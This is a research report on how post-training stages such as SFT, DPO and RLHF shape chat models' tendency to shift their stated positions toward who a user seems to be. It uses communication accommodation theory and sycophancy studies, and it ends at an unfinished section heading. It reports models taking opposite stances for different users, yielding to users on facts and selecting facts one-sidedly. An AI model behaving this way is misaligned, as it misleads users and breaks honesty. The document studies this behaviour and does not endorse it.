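# How post-training shapes a model's tendency to adapt its values to perceived audiences

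## The question, and how a chat model is trained

A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained to answer messages from a user. Such models answer different people differently. They may choose simpler words for a child, copy a user's slang, or take a different position on a contested question depending on who seems to be asking. People do this too. Social psychologists study it through communication accommodation theory, which describes how speakers adjust to sound more like their audience, adjust to sound less like it, or keep their own way of speaking.

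In an invented example, two people ask the same model whether their city should cap rent increases. One mentions that she rents a one-bedroom flat near the hospital where she works nights, and the other that he owns four flats and lets them out. Neither gives an opinion on the cap. The tenant gets the answer that a cap is worth having, because sudden increases force people out of homes near their work. The landlord gets the answer that a cap is probably a mistake, because owners respond by letting fewer flats and repairing them less. People make both arguments in real debates about rent, but the model has taken two positions on one question, and the conversations differed only in who seemed to be asking. In this report, such a change is a value shift, where "values" means the positions and priorities that a model expresses, with no claim about inner convictions.

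The shift could come from the text the model first learned from, since people in that text also talk differently to tenants and landlords. It could also come from post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The question is whether post-training makes the shift larger, smaller or different in kind, for instance by removing the copied slang but keeping the changed position. A closely related problem is sycophancy, in which a model moves toward a user's view because it is the user's. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) list different earlier studies that trace sycophancy to pretraining, to instruction tuning and to preference optimization. Judging between these findings requires knowing what happens at each stage.

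### What each stage rewards

In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a very long run of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and training raises the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Next came "midtraining" on a further 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and then a stage on long documents. The result is a base model, trained only to predict text, whoever wrote it. Predicting text well involves knowing how people write to a particular audience, such as a landlord, as well as how landlords themselves write.

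Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction tuning, is the first step of post-training. It teaches the model the format of following instructions, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*. Developers collect prompts with good replies and train the model to imitate those replies by raising the average of log π(y | x), where x is the prompt, y the example reply and π(y | x) the probability that the model gives to that reply. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open post-training recipe, used about 939,000 prompts. The example replies often come from other models. For the reasoning version of OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues generated many of them with the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Any habits those models have about audiences can pass to the new model.

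Preference optimization works from comparisons. A judge sees two replies to the same prompt and prefers one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model r, a second network that scores replies, by maximizing

log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ).

The logistic function σ converts the gap between the two scores into a value between 0 and 1, which is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the chosen reply. Developers then train the chat model to produce replies with a high value of r(x, y) minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the model's replies drift from those of its starting version. Training therefore rewards replies that the fitted model predicts a judge would like.

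Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It replaces r in the same logistic formula with β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which measures how much more probable a reply has become than it was under the starting version π_ref. Training directly on the stored pairs then raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one.

The user's description of herself is part of x in all of these formulas. If judges prefer a reply in favour of the cap when a tenant asks and a reply against it when a landlord asks, both RLHF and DPO can teach the model that dependence. If judges ignore who is asking, their preferences don't directly train the model to depend on it. In the open recipes, the judge is often not a person. For Tülu 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each of four replies from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The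 reply with the best average became the chosen one, and a random lower-scoring reply became the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues used no judge for the reasoning version of OLMo 3. They took the chosen reply from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much weaker model, Qwen3 0.6B. An experiment on these models can show the effect of DPO on those pairs, but it gives only indirect evidence about the effect of human approval.

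The last stage in these recipes is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem or an instruction to write exactly three paragraphs, and earns a fixed reward only if it passes. No program can check whether a rent cap is a good policy, so this reward cannot directly favour a position on it, though positions may still shift as a side effect. For OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues expanded this stage to roughly 100,000 prompts, including general chat. A language model judges the replies that no program can check, so a judge's preferences again affect the rewards.

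### A base model has no user

A base model continues text. Given the landlord's message, it may add a second paragraph in the landlord's voice, or a reply from another member of an online forum, or simply another question. The text contains no assistant unless the prompt sets one up. Anyone who compares a base model with its chat version therefore has to write a frame in which an answer is the likely continuation, and researchers have chosen different ones:

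- Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, add the word "Response:" after the question.
- Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, label the turns with plain User and Assistant tags.
- Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, avoid conversation and give every model the same text to complete, with four worked examples before a choice between A and B.
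- Yao and colleagues run each model twice, once on bare text and once inside the chat template, the fixed set of markers that chat training puts around each turn.

The choice of frame for the base model can reverse the measured effect of SFT. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much replies take on the informality of a request. A score of 0 means that replies to an informal request and to its standard version are equally informal, and 1 means that they differ in informality as much as the requests do. The base version of OLMo 2 7B (7B means seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model) scored 0.413 in the chat template and 0.023 in a transcript format. After SFT, the model scored 0.039, which is about nine tenths lower than the template score but slightly higher than the transcript score.

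No standard correction will fix this, because the frame affects some measures more than others. For British spelling, the same base model scored almost equally in both frames, 0.174 in the template and 0.171 in the transcript. Kou and colleagues therefore counted a decline between base and SFT only if it appeared under three different frames. For informality, only three of the six model lines they tested this way passed. The step from SFT to DPO is easier to interpret, since both versions use the chat template. Yao and colleagues had less trouble with their measure of deference. The template neither created nor removed the behaviour, although a few finer comparisons depended on it. They still had to leave the OLMo 2 base model out of their two-turn test because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

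The "base" model of OLMo 3 has already had some assistant training, and no frame can correct for that. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data in its midtraining to prepare it for post-training. Huang and Cai found that the tendency of OLMo 3 7B to give way to a user rises sharply when those data are added, before post-training begins. A comparison that starts from this base model will miss that part of the effect.

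### Why open model families matter

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. If a developer publishes one after every stage, anyone can ask each checkpoint the rent question and see after which stage the answers to the tenant and the landlord start to differ. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) accompanied the release of the OLMo 2 weights, training data, code and thousands of intermediate checkpoints, and Ettinger and colleagues did the same for every stage of OLMo 3. Tülu 3 is open only for post-training, since it starts from Llama 3.1, a base model made by Meta. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds Apertus 1.5, an open family with a different order of stages.

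| Model line | Starting point | Public checkpoints after the base model |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 7B base | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | OLMo 3 7B base | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | OLMo 3 7B base | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| OLMo 3 7B RL-Zero | OLMo 3 7B base | reinforcement learning only |
| Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B base | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
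| Apertus 1.5 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B base | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, final alignment stage |

The OLMo 3 lines are especially useful because they share a base model, so pretraining cannot explain a difference between them. RL-Zero skips SFT, so if a shift grows there, it can grow without training the model to imitate example replies.

Published checkpoints don't separate the effect of a training method from the effect of its data. If the gap between tenant and landlord widens from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint, the cause might be DPO itself or the particular preference pairs the developers used. Bhatia and colleagues address this by training the models themselves. They train the same base models on two different instruction datasets, saving a checkpoint every 100 or 500 steps, and then run different preference algorithms on the same preference data. Model size is another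 limit. The ten model lines that Kou and colleagues follow stage by stage stop at 32 billion parameters, and the main experiments of Yao and colleagues use models of 7 to 8 billion. It is an assumption that larger commercial models behave the same way at each stage.

Outsiders can do little more than assume how a closed model was trained. OpenAI has outlined its procedure for ChatGPT: a pretrained base model, SFT on ideal responses written by people or by existing models, then reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources. But the public gets only the finished model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers annually on what they reveal, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. An outsider can pose to ChatGPT as a tenant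 and then as a landlord and measure how much the answers differ, but cannot tell from this test which training stage caused the difference.

### Probability, odds and log-odds

Many of the measurements use a forced choice. The model must answer A (cap the rents) or B (do not), and researchers record the probability it gives each letter before it writes anything. The odds of A are the probability of A divided by the probability of B, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If A has a probability of 0.50, the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. At 0.75, the odds are 3 and the log-odds are 1.10. The log-odds are negative when the probability of A is below 0.50.

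The reason for using this scale shows up when two models differ in how sure they are. These numbers are invented:

| | Probability of A, tenant asks | Probability of A, landlord asks | Gap in probability | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.750 (odds 3) | 0.500 (odds 1) | 0.250 | 1.10 |
| Chat model | 0.983 (odds 57) | 0.950 (odds 19) | 0.033 | 1.10 |

In both models, replacing the landlord with the tenant multiplies the odds of A by three. Training has made the model surer of A whoever asks, which cuts the shift in probability to about an eighth of its former size but leaves the shift in log-odds unchanged. The case is realistic, since Yao and colleagues found that post-training made every model they tested much firmer in its answers. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the effect of a personal attribute as the change in log-odds when only that attribute changes. Huang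 and Cai also switch to log-odds when they compare individual questions, because a question that the model almost always answers the same way looks insensitive to pressure on the probability scale even when it is not.

The gap in log-odds better reflects what training did to the model's sensitivity, but the gap in probability is a better guide to the effect on users, who never see the log-odds. The tenant and the landlord in the second row, for example, will nearly always get the same answer. Yao and colleagues report both the movement in log-odds and the share of answers that change.

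Both scales depend on the forced choice. Yao and colleagues checked that the letter a model wrote matched the probabilities at least 98.5% of the time, apart from two base models that sometimes wrote no letter, but they did not test whether a longer reply would give the same answer. Bhatia and colleagues instead collected five free-text replies to each question and had GPT-4o classify each reply as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and found 92% agreement. A free-text reply can favour a cap with exemptions for small landlords, which a single letter cannot express, but the measurement then depends on how a second model classifies the reply.

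## When speakers move toward or away from their audience

Communication accommodation theory tries to explain why people change the way they talk from one listener to the next. Howard Giles, a Welsh social psychologist, and his colleagues developed it from the early 1970s because they thought linguists were describing these changes without explaining them. They first studied accents and switches between languages. In 1987 they extended the theory from speech to communication in general and gave it its present name. Although the theory is about people, it distinguishes several reasons for adjusting to a listener that produce similar behavior, and these reasons lead to different predictions about how post-training will affect a chat model.

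### Convergence, divergence and maintenance

Speakers converge when they become more like the person they are talking to. Giles and Ogay (2007), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, give the example of the 1973 Watergate hearings, where John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, matched the formality of his language to that of four senators who questioned him. Speakers diverge when they accentuate the differences. In maintenance, they keep their usual style whoever is listening. Giles, Coupland and Coupland (1991), in *Communication, context, and consequence*, point out that maintenance between ethnic groups is often a valued and even effortful way of holding on to an identity, though it can look like doing nothing.

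Researchers have mostly measured convergence in features of manner, such as speech rate, loudness, pauses and posture. A speaker can converge on some features while diverging on others or leaving them unchanged. In Montreal in the 1970s, some French Canadian shoppers used fluent English to ask an English-speaking shop assistant for a French-speaking one. They converged in language, but their request created distance. A chat model could likewise copy a tenant's slang while arguing against the rent cap, so researchers cannot infer a model's position from its style.

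Speakers can also converge upward or downward in social prestige. A job candidate who takes on an interviewer's upper-class accent converges upward. Emperor Hirohito converged downward after Japan's defeat in 1945, when he toured the country and for eight years spoke in the gentle, informal style of ordinary people. The public overwhelmingly approved. More often, the less powerful speaker converges toward the more powerful one. On Larry King's American talk show, King shifted his pitch toward President Clinton's, while guests of lower standing, such as Vice-President Dan Quayle, shifted theirs toward King's more than he did toward theirs.

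Bourhis (1984) asked pedestrians in Montreal for directions in English or French. Giles and Ogay report that 30% of the English speakers addressed in French answered in English, even when they knew enough French to reply, while only 3% of the French speakers addressed in English answered in French. They attribute the difference to the higher status and power that English speakers traditionally had in the city. Based on group size alone, we would expect the opposite pattern, because French speakers were the majority.

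### Motives and costs

In the earliest formal version of the theory, according to *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Gallois, Ogay and Giles, 2005), people are more likely to converge when they want the listener's approval and when the drawbacks seem small compared with the expected rewards. The reasoning is that people tend to like those who resemble them.

Natale (1975) provided some of the most direct evidence. He measured speakers' need for social approval and compared it with how far they shifted toward a conversation partner's loudness and pause length. Giles and colleagues report that speakers with a higher need for approval shifted more on both. But Natale did not experimentally vary this personality trait, so something that tends to accompany it, such as close attention to other people, could also explain the result.

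Much of the remaining case for an approval motive is indirect. In one experiment, people were more willing to volunteer help when a speaker matched their speech rate than when he spoke at a different rate. Giles and colleagues reason that if convergence has brought someone such rewards before, a wish for approval may often trigger it. They also admit that people can converge without seeking approval. In Thailand, many tourism workers become proficient in their visitors' languages while the visitors learn little Thai, and the workers' need to earn a living seems enough to explain this.

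A second motive is to be understood. Doctors, nurses and patients all told researchers that hospital staff should converge to patients' everyday language instead of using medical jargon. But divergence can help understanding too. A bilingual speaker may exaggerate a foreign accent so that listeners attribute a breach of manners to unfamiliarity, and a therapist may say less to encourage the patient to talk.

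The third motive, marking a social identity, explains why anyone would choose to sound different from their audience. *The language of intergroup distinctiveness* (Bourhis and Giles, 1977) is the best-known demonstration. Its participants were Welsh adults who valued their nationality and were learning Welsh, which only about a quarter of Welsh people spoke. During a weekly class in a language laboratory, they agreed to answer a survey about ways of learning a second language. Each sat in a booth while a man with a very English accent asked the questions in English. After a neutral question, he asked why they were learning what he called "a dying language with a dismal future".

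The learners answered the hostile question in broader Welsh accents than they had used for the neutral one. Some added Welsh words, and one woman stayed silent for a while, then quietly conjugated a rude verb. The comparison is within each person, so differences between people with strong and weak accents cannot explain the change. The learners had already stressed their Welshness when answering the neutral question, before any insult. An English-sounding voice may have been enough to make them diverge somewhat in what they said, and the insult then changed how they sounded.

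A later experiment by Bourhis and colleagues (1979) shows how much divergence depends on circumstances. Flemish students heard a French-speaking Belgian belittle their group in English. About half replied in Flemish, but only when the experimenter had emphasized the speaker's and students' group memberships and the students had known from the start that the speaker was hostile to Flemish aims. In a follow-up under the same conditions, the speaker switched to French for the hostile question, and nearly all the students switched to Flemish.

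Identity also explains why convergence has drawbacks. Giles and Ogay describe a student who adopts a professor's way of speaking. The professor may think the student is more competent, but the student may feel that he has lost part of himself, and other students who overhear him may call him a traitor.

### The audience that speakers believe they have

Speakers can only adjust to their idea of a listener, which may be wrong. Thakerar, Giles and Cheshire (1982) recorded pairs of people of unequal status who sounded similar at the start. The lower-status speakers began to talk faster and in a more standard accent, which is how they expected a high-status person to talk. Their partners slowed down and became less standard. Both believed they were converging, but the recordings showed them moving apart. Researchers therefore distinguish linguistic accommodation, which is what speakers measurably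 do, from psychological accommodation, which is what they intend.

Speakers can also converge to their listener's language while maintaining social distance. In Spain, Castilian speakers who tried speaking Catalan to Catalans often received a reply in Castilian. The Catalans were converging to the other person's language, but the effect was to keep outsiders out, because the norm at the time reserved Catalan for conversations between Catalans.

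Radio provides an unusually clean case because newsreaders cannot hear their audience. Allan Bell, a New Zealand linguist, found two stations that shared newsreaders and studios, a national station whose listeners had higher social status and a local community station. He counted how often each newsreader pronounced the *t* in words like "writer" like the *d* in "rider", an informal feature in New Zealand. All four newsreaders shifted considerably between the stations, and in the same direction. In *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics*, Bell reasons that the audience is the only plausible cause, because the speaker, the studio and the mix of news stayed the same. He also records the main criticism, that ruling out other factors is not direct evidence for the audience's influence.

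Bell built a general theory on findings like these in *Language style as audience design* (1984). It holds that a speaker's style is essentially a response to the people listening. The person addressed has the most influence, followed by other participants and then people who merely overhear. For example, a speaker of Hawaiian Creole shifted markedly toward standard English when he addressed a researcher, and about half as far when the researcher was in the group but not being addressed. Speakers can also adjust toward an absent group whose way of talking they want to evoke, which Bell calls referee design.

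The standard explanation at the time was that people speak more formally when they pay more attention to their own speech. Bell reanalysed an experiment in which a speaker sometimes faced away from the interviewer and sometimes heard noise through headphones that stopped him hearing his own voice. For the *th* in words like "thing", facing away reduced his use of the standard pronunciation by 24 percentage points without noise and by 9 with it. The noise had no consistent effect, lowering the standard form by 10 points when he faced the interviewer and raising it by 5 when he faced away. But for the *th* in words like "them", the noise had a larger effect than facing away. These figures come from a single speaker, so the radio study is better evidence for Bell's view.

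Speakers who misjudge a listener often over-accommodate, or adapt too much. Some nurses in homes for the elderly used baby talk with whole groups of residents, regardless of what each could understand. Residents who could look after themselves found it demeaning, although some much frailer residents found it comforting. Such talk still occurred among home-care assistants whose trainers had expressly forbidden it. Under-accommodation is the opposite fault, in which a speaker keeps to a familiar style although the listener needs a different one. An extreme case is continuing to speak a language the listener doesn't know when the two share another.

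### How listeners judge the adjustment

Listeners generally prefer speakers who converge, and rate them as warmer, more competent and more cooperative. They also consider why the speaker is converging. The table is based on examples from Gallois and colleagues.

| | The listener sees a friendly intention | The listener sees a hostile intention | The listener sees outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
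| Convergence | "She wants us to be friends": favourable | "She is making fun of my accent": unfavourable | "Her job requires it": less favourable, or unfavourable |
| Divergence or maintenance | "She is reminding me that this is not her first language": favourable | "She looks down on me": unfavourable | "She has had no chance to learn our ways": less unfavourable |

Group membership biases these judgements. Gallois and colleagues expect listeners to attribute convergence to goodwill when the speaker belongs to their own group, and to circumstances when the speaker is an outsider. Even accurate convergence can fail to seem friendly. West Indian immigrants in a British city believed they were adopting the speech of their white neighbours, and listeners could not tell the two groups apart. The white residents did not take this as friendly, because they were trying to lose the working-class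 dialect that the immigrants were approaching.

Strong norms can matter more than whether a speaker moves toward or away from the audience. Job interviewers, for instance, judge candidates by whether they speak as candidates should. How closely a reply matches a user's style is therefore a poor guide to whether the user will welcome it. An elderly user who receives a slow, simplified answer to a technical question may react as the independent residents did.

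### From tuning a message to believing it

Almost all of this evidence concerns how people speak, but Higgins and Rholes (1978) also studied what speakers themselves come to think. In their experiment, as described in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005), participants read a short essay about a man whose behaviour could look good or bad, depending on the reader. They then learned that a listener either liked or disliked the man, and had to describe him so that the listener could identify him.

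Participants wrote kinder descriptions of the man for a listener who liked him and harsher ones for a listener who disliked him. When they later tried to recall the original essay, their memories were skewed in the same direction as their messages, even when the first recall test came two weeks later. Knowing the listener's attitude did not have this effect on participants who expected to write a message but never wrote it.

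Echterhoff and colleagues then found that writing the message was not enough to change participants' memories either. Memories shifted when participants heard that the listener had correctly identified the man, but not when they heard that the listener had failed. They also shifted for a listener from the participants' own group but not for one from another group. The difference depended on how much participants trusted the listener's judgement of people, not on their mood. People can therefore adapt a message to an audience out of politeness without changing their own view. A changed message is weak evidence that a person has changed their mind, which is one reason to define a model's values as the positions it expresses.

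### Alignment without a motive

Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, offer a rival explanation that does not depend on speakers wanting approval or defending an identity. They argue that people in conversation become alike mainly through priming. Hearing a word or a sentence structure activates it in the listener's mind, which makes the listener more likely to use it in the next turn. This process is largely automatic and does not require the speaker to work out what the other person thinks. Speakers turn to more demanding reasoning about the listener only when priming fails to keep the two aligned.

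In an experiment by Branigan and colleagues (2000), two people took turns describing pictures. One of them was secretly working for the experimenters and read from a script, which described a cowboy as either "offering the banana to the robber" or "offering the robber the banana". The real participants tended to use the same structure for their next picture, and did so more often when it called for the same verb. Levelt and Kelter (1982) found that people asked "At what time do you close?" in Dutch tended to answer "At five o'clock", while those asked "What time do you close?" tended to answer "Five o'clock". Neither answer is more flattering to the person asking, and the choice between them has no obvious social purpose.

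Priming extends to how people picture a situation. When pairs of players described their positions in a maze to each other, some pairs came to speak of paths and others of shapes, and both members of a pair used the same scheme. People can picture a situation the same way without sharing values. Pickering and Garrod give the example of two people arguing over Britain's Conservative and Labour parties. They must agree on which parties they mean and roughly what those parties stand for, but can still disagree about which is better.

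Opinions can still follow the pattern that priming predicts. Fay and colleagues (2000) found that in five-person discussions, speakers' opinions about what mattered most tended to align with those of the person who had just spoken, while in ten-person discussions they tended to align with those of the dominant speaker. Pickering and Garrod accept that their model fits only the smaller groups. The larger groups look more like the convergence toward high-status speakers that Giles and colleagues describe.

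Other psychologists objected that priming explains too little. Brennan and Metzing (2004), in *Two steps forward, one step back*, argue that the account leaves out how flexibly people adapt to a particular partner. *Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?* (2004) argues for processes that are less automatic than priming but not fully deliberate. Pardo (2006) found that partners' pronunciation became more similar during a shared task, by an amount that depended on each person's role in the task and on the sex of the pair. Priming alone does not obviously explain either difference. In their reply, *The interactive-alignment model*, Pickering and Garrod continued to argue that modelling the other person plays a minimal role. They had already allowed that alignment becomes less automatic as a conversation departs from relaxed talk between two equals, which leaves room for social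 motives to strengthen or suppress it.

Priming offers only a partial explanation for the rent question. Neither the tenant nor the landlord has stated an opinion, so the model has none to repeat. Mentioning four flats could still make the answer more likely to include concerns associated with landlords. This would look like deference to the landlord even if the model had no tendency to please users.

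### Five predictions for chat models

Communication accommodation theory can explain almost any result after the fact, because it contains motives for moving closer, for moving away and for staying put. Gallois and colleagues accept that nobody can probably test the whole theory at once, and Bell describes its models as unwieldy. It is more useful to commit beforehand to what each mechanism would produce. The following predictions extend the two accounts from people to models:

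1. If matching works like priming, base models should already match a user's wording and style strongly, since they continue whatever text they receive. The match should follow the user's actual words more closely than any description of the user, and should not need preference optimization.
2. If training supplies something like an approval motive, convergence should increase after preference optimization, especially where judges prefer replies that resemble or agree with the user.
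3. If prestige matters, convergence should be selective. A model should follow users into formal standard English more readily than into a stigmatized dialect, and should move further toward users who seem to have high status.
4. If post-training gives the assistant a settled identity, the model should keep its own style and positions with different users. It might even diverge when a user attacks that identity, as the Welsh learners did.
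5. If a model relies on stereotypes, it should over-accommodate. An identity cue, which states no opinion, should then move the answer toward what people in that group supposedly want, and further than the individual user would like.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. During training, an approval motive might make the assistant agree with its audience more, while its style adapts to them less. A single "accommodation" score could then stay flat because these two large changes cancel out, so researchers need to measure style and position separately.

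The first prediction is also harder to test than it seems. A base model learns from text by people who were seeking approval or marking an identity, and it may imitate how those motives shaped their writing. Strong matching in a base model is therefore compatible with priming but does not prove it. A better test would vary the user's wording while keeping the description of the user fixed, and then do the reverse. The prompt frame also matters, as Kou and colleagues found for informality.

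### Reward in the place of approval

One objection is that a chat model has no social motives, such as wanting the landlord to like it or feeling loyalty to a group. If the theory requires such motives, only the priming account could apply to models.

The second prediction does not require a model to want approval, only to behave as if it did. Giles and colleagues infer people's wish for approval from a history in which convergence brought rewards. Preference optimization creates a comparable history, because it raises the probability of replies that a judge preferred. If judges have tended to prefer convergent replies, the model will produce more of them. The Thai tourist workers are perhaps a closer comparison than Natale's approval-seeking speakers, since their convergence can be explained by the rewards it brings.

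The comparison is looser on who gives the approval. A speaker usually wants to please the listener, while a model's training rewards replies that a judge rates highly, and that judge may be neither a tenant nor a landlord and is often another model. In Bell's terms, the judge resembles an absent reference group more than an addressee. The judge might prefer the same balanced answer for both users, and preference optimization would then reduce the shift between them. The second prediction therefore depends on what the judges preferred, and a fall in convergence would not show that reward is irrelevant.

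People hold back from converging when they would lose part of their identity or offend their own group. The penalty in RLHF, by contrast, keeps the model close to its starting version, so it helps preserve convergence if that version already converges strongly.

The analogy is weakest where accommodation depends on the relationship between speaker and listener. Echterhoff and colleagues' participants adopted the slant of their own messages only when they trusted the listener's judgement, and the Welsh learners broadened their accents because the insult targeted a group they belonged to. The reward formula has no term for trust or belonging. Developers can train a model to keep a steady character, which may help it hold its position when a user pushes back, but the same procedure with other preference data could teach it to give in. The fourth prediction therefore depends on what developers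 chose to reward, and the theory's account of why people defend an identity gives it little support.

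## Matching style, shifting a stance and playing a role

Testing these predictions requires a rule for distinguishing a change in a model's position from a change in its style. A value shift is a change in the stance a model expresses on a contested question when only the information about the user changes. The question stays the same, and the task is still to give the model's own answer. The new information must not include arguments or evidence about the question, because a good argument can change an answer regardless of who makes it.

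Several other kinds of adaptation can look like a value shift. These examples continue the invented rent case:

| Adaptation | Example | Why it is not a value shift |
|---|---|---|
| Matching wording or dialect | The tenant writes in slang and gets slang back | The position on the cap is the same |
| Choosing which true facts to stress | The tenant reads mostly about evictions and the landlord mostly about repairs, but both read that a cap is worth having | The conclusion is the same |
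| Advice that fits the user's goals | The landlord learns how to protect his income if the cap passes | The advice takes no position on whether it should pass |
| Yielding on a fact | The landlord wrongly insists that the city already has a cap, and the model gives in | Anyone can check the answer |
| Playing an assigned role | The model argues against the cap after an instruction to answer as the head of a landlords' association | The position belongs to the role |

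Yielding on a fact is a form of sycophancy, but it is an error rather than a change of values. Selective use of facts is harder to classify. If every fact in the reply to the landlord counts against the cap, the reply amounts to a position even if it never states one. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, used a panel of three language models to check replies from 13 chat models for one-sided selection. The panel found that replies left out one side's facts 9% of the time when the model knew nothing about the user, 20% when it had a description of the user's political group and 28% when it had the user's opinion. One-sided selection therefore has to count as evidence about stance, while a change of emphasis that keeps the overall balance does not.

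### A described user and an assigned role

A prompt can describe the user to the model or assign the model a persona to adopt. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) distinguishes three ways of assigning a persona, none of which describes the user: "You are a Hispanic woman", "Think of a Hispanic woman", and a mock interview that the model continues as one of the speakers.

Experiments with assigned personas measure the range of positions a model can express. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven models answer the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 political statements, as 200,000 invented people. Llama 3.1 70B's answers covered 49% of the test's two-dimensional map. This coverage measures versatility, and the same model might still give every user an identical answer when it has no assigned persona.

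*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of prompt directly. Six commercial models were asked to agree, disagree or stay neutral on 418 statements from the Wahl-o-Mat, a German website that matches voters with parties. Some prompts began with "I am" and others with "You are", followed by the name, party, gender, birth year and education of a leading politician. Each model received a score out of 100 for its agreement with each party, with half credit on a statement when only one of the two was neutral.

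The "I am" and "You are" prompts produced nearly the same pattern of answers. In a 2024 version of the paper, Batzner and colleagues report that ChatGPT 3.5 scored 54.7 for agreement with the conservative CDU-CSU when the prompt named no politician. It scored 63.4 after "I am Friedrich Merz", who led the party's group in parliament, and 67.8 after "You are Friedrich Merz". When the prompts named the Green leader, agreement with the Greens rose from 63.5 to 73.0 after "I am" and to 70.0 after "You are". Batzner and colleagues conclude that tests like theirs cannot establish sycophancy. They prefer the term "persona-based steerability", which describes the change without implying flattery.

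Even so, researchers should not pool the two results, because the same score means different things under each prompt. A model that plays Merz perfectly would score close to 100 for agreement with his party, while a model that keeps its own position when Merz is the user would stay at 54.7. A score in the sixties is therefore too low for the first prompt and too high for the second. If post-training made a model better at playing roles and less likely to shift its position for users, the first score would rise and the second would fall, so their average might not change.

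The similarity may also come from the wording of the prompts, since neither asked for the model's own view. After "I am Friedrich Merz", the model had to answer "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" to each statement. It could reasonably have answered on his behalf.

Fu and colleagues gave five models both an assigned political persona and a described user, and varied the two separately. The persona explained up to 25% of the variation in where a model's answers stood politically, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far information about the user shifted those answers.

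### Identity cues and opinion cues

"I think a cap would be a mistake" is an opinion cue. "I own four flats" is an identity cue rather than an opinion cue, because an owner may well favour a cap. Both are explicit, but a model may also have to infer who the user is or what they think. Someone who mentions "my tenants" is probably a landlord, and someone who asks whether politicians should "dictate" rents probably opposes the cap.

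It is hard to test how a model responds to opinions it must infer from a user's wording, because loaded words change the question as well as the impression of the user. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked matched questions about "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They acknowledge that such terms can carry different assumptions, so when the answer changes, the model may be responding to the assumption rather than the user. Separately, they kept the question fixed and added a short biography giving the user's political ideology, race, gender, age and education. Ideology affected the answers far more than the other four.

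A political label is close to the border between identity cues and opinion cues. "I am a conservative" gives no opinion on rent caps, so it is an identity cue, but it leaves less to guess than "I am 60". Fu and colleagues' identity cues are even closer to the border, because each describes one of nine groups from a typology by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and includes a profile of the group's politics. Each of their opinion cues is a first-person story that argues for one side, using only facts the model already has. This keeps out new evidence, but some of the effect could come from the argument itself rather than from the user's holding the opinion.

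### From a group to an opinion

An identity cue moves an answer toward the user's view in two steps. The model has to guess the view from the group, and then move toward the guess. Suppose that a model moves m points toward any user whose opinion it knows, and that it puts the probability that a landlord opposes the cap at p. With probability p it should move m points against the cap, and with probability 1 − p it should move m points in favour. The average shift against the cap is therefore

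m × p − m × (1 − p) = m × (2p − 1).

If m is 2 points and p is 0.8, the shift is 1.2 points. If p is 0.5, there is no shift, even though the model readily defers to stated opinions. There is also no shift if m is 0, however confidently the model predicts what landlords think. A model that passes an identity test may therefore have no stereotypes about landlords, or it may not defer to their opinions.

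Group membership is often weak evidence of a person's opinion. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares groups in American surveys whose majorities disagree, and notes that on many questions the full spread of answers is similar in both groups. If 55% of landlords opposed the cap, the formula would justify a shift of only 0.2 points. A model that moved the full 2 points would treat a slim majority as unanimous. Polling data can supply a realistic value of p. The LessWrong post *Two new datasets for evaluating political sycophancy in LLMs* uses Pew figures on how many Trump and Harris supporters agree with each statement.

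In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models which answer the user wanted to hear on 30 divisive questions. The models named the Democratic answer 87% of the time for a self-described progressive Democrat and 19% of the time for a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel caution that these reports may not reflect how a model produces its own answers. Priming could also shift a model's answers toward the user's views without any guess about the user.

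Fu and colleagues found that the models that moved most in response to an identity tended to move least in response to a stated opinion. This contradicts the formula's assumption that a model moves equally far toward guessed and stated opinions, so a test of one kind of cue cannot replace a test of the other.

### Measuring the shift

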